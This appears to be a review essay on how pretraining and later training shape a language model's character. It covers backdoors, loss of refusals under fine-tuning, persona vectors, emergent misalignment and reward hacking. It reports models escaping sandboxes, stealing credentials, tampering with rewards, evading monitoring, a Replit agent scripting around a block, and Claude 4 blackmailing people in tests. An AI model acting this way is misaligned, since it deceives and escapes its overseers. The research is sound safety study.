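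*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* used a more natural cue. Its model expressed conservative views only when it was confident that the user was conservative, and a second version did the same with liberal views. The researchers compared adversarial training with ordinary training on inputs that were not designed to provoke the behaviour. According to *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ordinary training alone can remove a backdoor from smaller models. Other researchers have removed many planted behaviours just by training the model to talk like a pirate.

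### What makes a late change last

How well a behaviour survives further training probably depends partly on whether that training covers the situations in which the behaviour appears. Ordinary safety data seldom contains the cue for a backdoor, so little of it trains directly against the hidden response. Harmless examples do bear directly on refusals, because nearly every one shows an assistant immediately starting to help, and refusals are decided in the opening words of a response.

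Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because training a model to talk like a pirate can also disturb backdoors. All of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights, so a large enough change to those weights for any purpose can disturb them. This fits the finding that the size of the training steps strongly affects refusals. It may also help explain why the optimiser affects how long a backdoor lasts.

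Variety in the original training also seems to make its effects harder to undo. Huang and colleagues found this for refusals. Tice and colleagues used aligned documents that approached each decision in thousands of different ways, and the resulting change held up well under further training. Their result is only suggestive here, because the documents also came before post-training and the test measured something other than refusal.

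### Defences and how well they work

The simplest defence is to limit how much fine-tuning can change the model, as low-rank training does by freezing the original weights. Guo and colleagues compared low-rank training with ASAM, a method that looks for weights at which small further changes would do little harm. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning the standard models on Alpaca.

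| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 75% | 71% | 64% | 58% |
| ASAM | 63% | 69% | 33% | 60% |
| Low-rank training | 2% | 45% | 5% | 9% |

Low-rank training worked well for Qwen and for small amounts of data. It also kept Llama's knowledge score at 65 per cent after 5,000 examples, compared with 28 per cent after full fine-tuning. But Llama still refused less often as the amount of data grew. ASAM gave hardly any protection at the larger scale.

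Bach and colleagues instead select which examples to train on. They found that examples producing unusually large gradients did the most damage to safety. Many of these were questions with very short answers, unlike the long replies that aligned models normally give. Their method keeps the 20 per cent of the data whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. After training on Dolly with this method, Llama gave harmful answers 4.9 per cent of the time and Qwen 5.8 per cent, about half the rates with randomly selected examples. When they trained a smaller Qwen model on four tasks in a row, the rate was 6.0 per cent with their method, 11.8 per cent with random selection and 16.6 per cent with standard training. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered the rate to 3.0 per cent, but reduced performance on the tasks by about two points.

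Selecting training examples to preserve safety is less effective when the training itself is aggressive. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but the rate of harmful answers still exceeded 50 per cent in every version of Llama they tested.

Repairing a model's safety training may be more practical than preventing its loss. Since a few dozen safety examples restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' models, a company could add a short round of safety training after each customisation and then test the model again. In the two Llama models whose abilities Guo's team tracked during the repair, most scores stayed about the same or improved, though one reading-test score fell by 11 points. The experiment did not establish whether the repaired models would be any more likely to keep refusing after further fine-tuning. Like the constraint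 on the first few tokens described earlier, all these defences work only if whoever does the training chooses to use them.

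## Measuring how much late-stage training can change

If a hundred harmless examples can break a model's refusals, a short, late stage of training can change behaviour a great deal. Researchers disagree about what makes such large changes possible. Some think late training only has to select among characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining, so a little data is enough. Others think late training, especially reinforcement learning, forms the model's values directly, and will do so more as developers spend more on it.

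### The persona selection model

Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic published the persona selection model in February 2026, crediting several earlier writers with the idea. They propose that a model learns to simulate characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished model behaves.

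One way to predict the effect of a training example is to ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, someone who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and a model trained to use them also stated that the United States has 38 states.

A strict version of the idea treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is, and updates by Bayes' rule:

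$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'}P(y\mid x,c')\,P(c')}$$

Here c is a character, x is a request and y is the answer in the training example. Suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent probability that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious programmer would leave a security hole in 50 per cent of answers, compared with 2 per cent for a competent one. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 20 per cent, and a second raises it to 86 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 1 per cent. Researchers at Anthropic consider this strict version somewhat too strong, and real fine-tuning needs far more than two examples. But it explains how narrow data could have broad effects and why the wording of the request matters.

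Some of the evidence comes from odd behaviour that nobody would have trained on purpose. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. These cases show that pretraining material influences the Assistant's behaviour. However, they are hand-picked, so they don't show how much of its ordinary behaviour comes from pretraining.

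### Traits inside the network

Researchers can also look for characters in a model's internal activity. Runjin Chen and others introduced a method for this in 2025. They have a model write one set of answers in an evil character, for example, and another in a harmless one. They average the internal activity at one layer of the network over each set and subtract:

$$v=\bar{h}^{+}-\bar{h}^{-}$$

The result, v, is a persona vector. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activity while it writes makes the answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less evil. Researchers call this steering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents steering as the mechanistic counterpart of training a character through data, since it needs no retraining.

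Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the point at which such vectors first appear. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 copies of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 saved at different points in its base training. Because base models do not reliably follow instructions, the team described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text. Working vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and earlier copies wrote too poorly to test. Humour barely appeared even by the end.

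Vectors from the early copies could still steer the fully post-trained model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). During post-training, supervised fine-tuning made only impoliteness harder to induce. Evil and sycophancy became harder to induce after preference training, and the reinforcement learning that followed added little. Most of these results also held for Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on different data, but its early vectors for evil had almost no effect after post-training.

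Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that developers should intervene on personas during pretraining, especially its earliest stages, but this doesn't follow from their results. A model has to represent cruelty somehow to predict stories about cruel people well, so a vector for evil that appears early in pretraining is evidence that the model can portray evil. A disposition depends on how often the assistant uses that ability. When Tice and colleagues measured a disposition directly, documents added at the end of base training changed it more than documents spread throughout.

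The assistant character also seems to have roots in pretraining. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's internal activity for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the model's default behaviour was close to the consultant end.

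The team then took this direction, the assistant axis, from two post-trained models and used it to steer the corresponding base models. Given the opening "My job is to", the steered base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about religious callings. So the axis already represented mostly helpful humans before post-training, which apparently added the association with being an AI.

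Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to this character. Models instructed to play a harmful persona gave harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same questions without those instructions. Models also drifted when no one tried to mislead them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant's end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well. When the team prevented the models' activity from falling below its typical level on the axis, harmful answers to persona prompts fell by nearly 60 per cent with no overall loss of ability. All three models are open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer assistants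 may be harder to move away from this character.

### What the model may leave out

"The Persona Selection Model" leaves open how complete its account is, including whether anything besides the Assistant character could pursue goals. One possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If a company trained a model to keep users engaged, the model might learn to change character whenever a user seemed bored. The system as a whole would then seek engagement even though none of its characters did, and studying the Assistant would not reveal this.

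One of their experiments found that the Assistant's preferences also showed up outside its own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a task Claude tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. In one version, the model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. Its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's lines. They suggest that the character's traits may affect other text the model writes, but they also list explanations in which the model itself has acquired preferences.

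The evidence from inside the network may also be biased, because existing tools could be better at finding representations that post-training reused than ones it created. One study found that under 1 per cent of the features it examined were specific to the post-trained model, and many of these were connected with refusal or the chat format. Because this figure only counts features, it is weak evidence of how much they affect behaviour.

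The largest uncertainty is what happens as post-training scales up. Neural networks have learned to play superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples and so no characters to imitate. Researchers at Anthropic expect that far more post-training would give a language model more opportunity to learn goals in this way. They had not noticed their account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this was an impression and they did not measure it.

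### The argument from compute

The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios in which advanced AIs turn on people, and some readers worried that future models would learn from them. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) replies that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and that the late stages of training matter more. If text about AI were decisive, it argues, Claude 4 would resemble the Terminator, but the model mostly behaves as Anthropic trained it to. Claude 4 even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most writing on the internet does not. When it misbehaves, as with sycophancy, the cause is more often something that post-training rewarded.

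This is good evidence that post-training can change a lot, but it is compatible with the persona selection model, because a developer could select a character who cares about animals even if such characters are uncommon in the corpus. The argument also applies mostly to familiar situations. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 fell back on its pretraining in the blackmail scenario because its safety training had not covered such settings.

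AI Futures Project expects training on problems with checkable answers to matter more over time. Even if the problems are only mathematics or code, solving them might teach a model to value success and power and to treat other rules as obstacles. Its essay gives the example of an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the edit.

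The essay also dismisses the experiment in which Hu and colleagues trained models on documents about reward hacking, because realistic post-training removed most of the effect. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2025. Tice and colleagues have since found that most of the effect of their aligned documents survived post-training, although that post-training didn't include reinforcement learning.

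The forecast is based on shares of compute. Citing an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, the essay suggests that reasoning training would grow from 1–10 per cent of a model's compute to 50 per cent by 2026. The essay acknowledges that it has no formal argument linking a stage's share of compute to its share of a model's values.

The forecast is hard to check because leading developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. By February 2026, late-stage training accounted for more than half the compute behind at least one product, Cursor's coding model. In Olmo 3, the long reinforcement learning run used about a tenth of the combined chip-days for that run and pretraining. The direction of the forecast looks right, but the typical figure for a leading model in 2026 is unknown. Even an accurate forecast would not show how much late-stage training shapes character, because a stage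 can use more compute without having more influence.

### Small datasets with broad effects

Emergent misalignment provides a more direct test. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that this did not happen in controls that used secure code or insecure code presented as educational. Therefore, neither fine-tuning itself nor the insecure code alone was enough to cause the effect.

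OpenAI found the same effect well beyond programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much, so the bad data did more than undo safety training.

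Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number that doesn't describe a character, so the broad misbehaviour that resulted suggests that the model already had something for the reward to strengthen. The trained model's written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

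To find what had changed, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Of the 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they called the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary documents, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

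Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated this work on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned matching copies on good advice. They asked every copy eight open questions, 30 times each. The table shows the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned. The last column is for models fine-tuned on good advice while the team strengthened a single feature.

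| Model | After good advice | After bad advice | Good advice, strongest feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25–35% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | under 1% | 17–28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | under 1% | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | under 1% | 21–27% | 16% |

Features chosen at random almost never had this effect. However, the team selected the promising features by hand and used another language model to judge the answers.

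Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated the features. They found many pages about fictional villains, domination and control, and a lot of sarcasm. Fine-tuning on those pages, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, produced at most 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and at that rate about a third of the answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, fine-tuning Gemma 3 on them raised the rate to 10.4 per cent, with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers inspired by random pages gave 4.0 per cent.

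One of their interpretations is that the villains came from pretraining and fine-tuning only attached one to the assistant's role. The search cannot prove this, because the models' pretraining data is secret and the pages came from another corpus. A direct test would remove such pages from pretraining and then try to induce the misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues came closest to this test, but their filter targeted text about AI. All their models became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, so stories about AI are evidently not the only source of bad characters.

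The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 per cent, although that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal even after 180 steps.

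These results fit both accounts. A few thousand examples turned a model that almost never gave malicious answers into one that often did, so late training can change a model's behavior a great deal. But the examples contained nothing about robbing banks, so the model must have learned about such conduct elsewhere. If it already had a stock of characters to draw on, that would explain how so little data could change it so much, and why a small amount of unrelated good advice could change it back. Elasticity could also explain the quick return, but it less easily explains why the first change was toward malice.

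When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5 per cent bad data, before the tests detected any misbehaviour. A developer could therefore change a model's character slightly without seeing any sign of the change in its answers.

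### Reward hacking on a large scale

Developers do not normally train assistants on bad advice, but they do run reinforcement learning on tasks that a model can cheat at. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on the company's coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when they trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model showed more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

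In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. They trained two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming contests with deliberately weak checks. When the prompt described the possible cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most settings. Their average misalignment across several tests was only about 4 to 6 per cent in the worst runs.

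The team also removed the descriptions from the prompt and first trained the models on documents about the cheats. The Olmo models learned to cheat, while the GPT-OSS models did not. The Olmo models' misalignment scores averaged 6 to 13 per cent, and much of that came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague, which the worst run failed 65 per cent of the time. The smaller Olmo also became slightly more misaligned in comparison runs where cheating was impossible, which makes the result less striking. In another set-up, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned after learning to cheat. Learning to cheat can therefore lead to other misconduct, but not reliably in models and training runs of this size.

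Anthropic has since tried a much larger run. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments where they knew a model could cheat. They consider this a plausible proxy for a real training run at a company that had not worked hard to prevent cheating.

The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, went far beyond cheating on code. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, even after describing the systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to evade safety monitoring and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. This comparison shows that the reinforcement learning run caused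 the change, but by itself it cannot separate the effect of the opportunities to cheat from that of long training on difficult tasks.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no way to earn a high score by misbehaving. The team found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task in hand. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. This looks more like the drive for success that AI Futures Project predicted than the exaggerated malice that follows training on bad advice. Researchers could still use the persona selection model to describe Hacker-Opus as a character, such as an employee who will do anything to meet a target. But if they can fit any behavior to that model by naming a suitable character afterwards, it explains less than it seems to. A fairer test would be to predict the character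 before training begins.

The same pattern makes such changes hard to catch, because they may not appear in a test without a grader. In its assessment of real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Anthropic also had AI agents devise alignment training, but it did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

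### Training a character on purpose

Companies also use post-training to give an assistant a particular personality, but they publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) therefore built a public version of the process in *Open Character Training*. They wrote 11 short constitutions, each describing a character (sarcastic, loving, poetic or misaligned, for example) in about ten first-person statements. They applied each constitution to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which their developers had already post-trained.

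The process has two stages. In the first, a larger model answers requests in character, and the smaller model being trained answers them normally. DPO then trains the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers. In the second stage, the smaller model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then learns from them through supervised fine-tuning. These texts give it more detail about the character than the ten statements contain.

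Self-descriptions are unreliable, so the team measured which traits the models chose to express. They named two traits from a list of about 150, told the model to adopt one without revealing which, and had another model judge which one the answer expressed. They used 25,000 such choices to rank the traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three learned the loving character.

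In the cross-tuning results, models with different bases kept many of their differences after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Here, as the higher correlation indicates, the same deliberate training removed much of the difference between three companies' models, using a relatively small set of added weights. A developer can therefore shrink the base model's share of the variation in character by training character directly. The models were small, though, and the test measured style and temperament more than conduct under pressure.

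The new characters were fairly robust to prompting. The team told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves, and trained a classifier to recognise which of the 11 characters had written each answer. Characters created only by a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant, while trained ones were the most robust on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model continued the conversation. The classifier's score for recognising the intended character, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. For models trained without the self-reflection stage, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84.

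Maiya and colleagues tried to dislodge the characters with prompts but did not train the models further on other data, so their tests don't show whether the characters would survive later training. A character that withstands a clever prompt might still fade after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, as refusals often do. The team tested general ability for only three of the characters. The loving character and one devoted to human flourishing had little effect on most scores. The misaligned character lowered Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge exam from 67 to 54 per cent, perhaps because its constitution called for subtly wrong answers.

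Post-training can also change the character of a product that millions of people already use. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more flattering and more ready to endorse users' doubtful ideas. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that several changes had combined badly, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users noticed the difference at once, even though OpenAI had not pretrained a new base model for the update. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version, so the episode doesn't show how easily further training would have removed the flattery.

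## Where the comparison with parenting holds and where it breaks

One way fine-tuning differs from raising a child is that developers can return to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did to fix GPT-4o's flattery. Parents can't do this with a child. The comparison also depends on pretraining resembling heredity, which is doubtful.

### Looking for a model's genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each holding two bits of information, for a total of about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and their strengths hold much of what a person has learned. There are roughly 17,000 synapses for every bit of genome, so genes cannot specify what an adult knows. They build a brain that can learn, and most of what it comes to know is learned from experience.

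Pretraining sets a model's weights directly from human text, so a base model can come out of it fluent in French, whereas no baby is born knowing the language. A model with 6.9 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes, roughly 18 times the size of the human genome. In an online debate about comparing pretraining with evolution, a defender of the comparison argued that a short program can unfold into a very long one, and that synapses probably contain a lot of redundancy. Both points are fair, and a genome may well specify more than its size suggests.

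Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, drew the same contrast on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate people instead of running evolution. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* reports that Patel added that evolution has to fit everything into a small amount of DNA, so it comes closer to finding a way of learning than to storing knowledge.

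*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a model something like a genome by pretraining it only on artificial sequences, each in a newly invented "language". The researchers then showed the model human text and measured how many bits it needed to predict each byte. The figure fell steadily from eight, which is equivalent to guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. Pretraining had given the model a way of learning but no knowledge of any human language. An ordinary language model has to get both from its corpus, so its pretraining corresponds to a child's genes and also to much of the child's growing up.

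### Heredity as a set of rewards

Genes may also shape what people want. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which holds that people learn their values during life, starting from simple reward circuits that genes hard-wire into the brain. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that twin studies find many political, religious and moral values moderately heritable. He also argued that if genes only set up crude rewards before birth, their influence should shrink as experience accumulates. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood, according to a review he cites.

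The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, argues that heredity and lifelong learning are compatible. People inherit different reward functions, so they find different things satisfying. Over the years they try out jobs, cities and friends, and settle into what suits them. In a reply to Miller, Byrnes imagined a sheltered girl with an inborn leaning towards authoritarianism. She will not become an authoritarian until she hears the arguments for it, so her genes affect her politics more at 30 than at 8. This explains why heritability rises with age, although Byrnes admits that nobody knows what sort of reward function would produce such a leaning.

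Miller also says that the family home has relatively little effect on many values, but this claim is less secure than the same claim about personality. Pooled twin correlations suggest that the home affects social values more than genes do, though they come from few studies. What developers hope to instil is also closer to values than to extraversion, so even the human evidence gives them less reason for pessimism than the personality results suggest.

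If Byrnes is right, the usual comparison may have the stages the wrong way round. Genes set a person's rewards, while developers set a model's during post-training. A participant in another forum discussion pointed out that if children turn out differently because they inherit different reward circuits, AI developers control the corresponding source of difference between models. Reinforcement learning would then resemble heredity more than parenting, and we should expect it to have large effects. The timing fits poorly, though, because a brain's rewards operate from birth to death, while a model's usually begin after it has trained to imitate trillions of tokens of text, and they stop at release.

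Other writers draw the comparison differently. Jafari, in *Raising AI*, compares pretraining to inherited tendencies, post-training to family and society, and the rules that govern a model in use to institutions. Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, counts all the training data as nurture. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the whole of training to natural selection, which shaped people to have descendants but produced people who use contraception. One reply to them uses selective breeding as the comparison instead, because developers, like dog breeders, choose the environment and which behaviour to favour.

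| Comparison | In the place of genes | In the place of upbringing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as heredity | Pretraining | Post-training | Pretraining supplies knowledge and manners, which genes do not |
| All training as nurture | Network design and learning method | Every stage of training | Does not separate the stages |
| Training as natural selection | All training | What the model picks up during a conversation | Developers choose the data and the rewards |
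| Training as selective breeding | All training | What the model picks up during a conversation | Breeders wait for useful mutations, while training adjusts each weight |
| Rewards as heredity | The reward in reinforcement learning | What the model learns from pursuing it | The reward arrives late and stops at release |
| Pretraining as culture | Network design and learning method | Pretraining as peers and culture, post-training as parents | The model starts without a child's drives |

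The last row seems the closest fit, and it undermines the use of twin studies to predict how strong fine-tuning will be. Nearly everyone in a twin study usually grew up in the same culture. Because the study explains only differences between people, it can't measure the effect of what that culture gives to all of them. A twin study in France, for example, would find almost no differences in whether people speak French, so it couldn't show where they got the language. We therefore can't use the finding that genes matter a lot and homes only a little to compare the influence of a culture with that of a home.

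Harris notes that immigrants' children speak like their friends rather than their parents, which suggests that the large amount of speech children hear from other people can outweigh a smaller amount of deliberate teaching at home. But the timing differs for a language model. A child hears friends and parents during the same years and keeps meeting friends after leaving home, whereas a model is pretrained on its corpus first and fine-tuned afterward.

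### Raising a model like a child

Viteri asks readers to imagine an AI with a loving mother, playmates and a place in a wider community. Viteri thinks it would turn out fairly human because data matters more than design, though many alignment researchers would expect it to turn out alien anyway. Viteri concludes that alignment researchers should try to be "good parents".

Byrnes objected in the comments that a childhood works on a learner that already wants things. A loving family does nothing for a rock, and it would do little for a program that wanders around the house until it finds a chess set and then plays against itself for ten years. Most children, by contrast, play with other children because they enjoy it, without being made to. Byrnes then considered a system trained to predict video of family life. It would say "I'm hungry" when people usually say it. If it also had an internal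 signal for its own hunger, it would learn to ignore the signal, because the signal doesn't help it predict the video.

Viteri replied that programmers do have to build something in, but only a little, and that the argument was about systems like GPT-4, not chess programs. This makes the claim more plausible but less interesting. GPT-4 resembles people because it learned from an enormous amount of their writing, which no child does, so the resemblance is poor evidence of how a childhood would affect an AI.

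Viteri also doubts that GPT-3 would behave much differently from a recurrent network, an older design, if both had learned to predict text equally well. If Viteri is right, most of the base model's influence in cross-tuning experiments comes from its training text and little from its architecture. This would be worth testing, because the experiments so far have changed both at once.

Viteri goes further and suggests that competition favours minds that cooperate on a large scale, so even octopuses able to build language models would have developed roughly human values. If so, every stage of training would matter less. As a counterexample, Byrnes pointed to people who are capable and charming but have no conscience. But Viteri expects competitive pressure to act too slowly to make the first powerful AIs safe, so the choice of training data matters as much as before.

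There is also some disagreement about who the parents would be. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, accepts that people are raising AI but argues that De Kai misidentifies the parents. The developer, the millions of people who wrote the corpus, and the users whose ratings become rewards all have an obvious claim. Twin researchers can define a home by its address, but a model has no equivalent, so anyone who measures the effect of "upbringing" on models must first decide whose influence to count.

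### How far the likenesses go

Both literatures find that what comes first has a large influence, but the contrast with later influences is much weaker in models. In the cross-tuning experiments, the base model mattered only somewhat more than the fine-tuning data for cognitive biases, and political stances followed the data. Genes also remain active throughout life, whereas a pretraining corpus has no effect after pretraining except through the weights, which later training may preserve or overwrite. Tice and colleagues found that documents added late had more effect than documents spread throughout training, so data does not seem to have more influence just because it comes first.

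The second supposed similarity, that later influences have little effect, mostly fails. Post-training created sycophancy almost from nothing in most of the model families that Gupta and colleagues tested, and training on one loving character made three companies' models much more alike. Within fine-tuning, only the choice between ordinary assistant datasets might have an effect as small as the home's near-zero effect on personality, and only for traits that neither dataset demonstrates.

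People and models can both return to earlier tendencies, but probably for different reasons. Byrnes argues that people do so because they never stop learning. Children learn what is rewarding around their parents, then leave home and learn what is rewarding elsewhere, and the same inborn standards determine what they find rewarding in both places. A model has no inborn standards, so the effect of further training depends on the new data, which may or may not move the model towards its pretrained behaviour. The evidence for elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretrained behaviour, is mixed, and the longest test by Tice and colleagues found no return at all.

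*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) considers comparing copies of a model saved during pretraining with children at successive ages. It warns that similar learning curves are only a correlation and do not show that children and models learn by the same mechanism. Even matching ages to training steps is uncertain, because what children and models learn from differs in amount, kind and order.

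The comparison with parenting holds best for chance differences. Copies of one base model fine-tuned on the same data differ according to the random seed, much as identical twins raised together still differ. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, seeds accounted for about as much of the variance as the nonshared environment does in human personality, but this is a coincidence, since both figures depend on measurement error and would shrink with a longer test. Because of these chance differences, a single child or training run is weak evidence about the method used. Researchers can measure the noise in training directly by repeating a run as often as their budget allows, whereas Plomin and others have to infer it in people from the variance left over after accounting for genes and shared environment.

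Harris's idea that children learn how to behave in each setting separately also has a parallel in models. Claude 4's training in chat did not stop it from blackmailing people in tests where it worked as an agent, and Hacker-Opus behaved well where there was no grader. Parents are familiar with good conduct that doesn't carry over from the setting where it was taught, so their experience may be a useful guide here. But bad conduct sometimes spreads much more widely in models than in people. A model trained to give bad advice about cars can go on to recommend robbing a bank, which few people would do after learning to give the same advice.

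### Differences that change the expected strength of fine-tuning

Byrnes gives reasons why parents have so little control over what their children learn. Parents cannot see inside a child's head, so they can reward only what they notice. The child may not care for their praise. Their rewards also compete with those the child's own brain produces all day, such as the private pleasure of a defiant thought. The first two columns of the table below follow Byrnes's comparison, and the third applies it to reinforcement learning.

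| | The child's own reward | Parents' praise | A developer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Goes to the exact thought | Misses whatever the parents do not see | Misses whatever the grader does not see |
| Effect | Always rewarding | May be unwelcome | Acts directly on the weights |
| Frequency | Perhaps 3,000 times a day | A few times a day | For every answer that training scores |

Byrnes means the frequencies only as an illustration, but the gap between them is large. Over 18 years, 3,000 rewards a day come to about 20 million, while five words of praise a day come to about 33,000. Developers don't have to compete with another source of reward. They can score millions of answers and change a model's weights directly, whereas a child can ignore praise. This is a strong reason to expect more from fine-tuning than from parenting, but developers, like parents, can still reward the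 wrong behavior. A grader that checks only the finished work will reward a model that cheated without getting caught.

The possibility of starting again also makes fine-tuning stronger. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) writes fine-tuning as

$$\theta' = \mathrm{FT}(\theta, D, c)$$

where θ is the parent model's weights, D the new data, c the training settings and θ′ the resulting weights. The parent's weights are an input, and a developer who has kept a copy can use them again with a different D or c. A family that regrets its approach to a teenager cannot return to the age of five. A developer can fine-tune ten copies and release the best. If their scores on some test follow a bell curve, the best of ten will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, with no improvement in the method. Part of that gain will disappear on a second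 test, because some of the winner's lead was luck in the measurement. Selection can also favour a model that merely looks good on the test.

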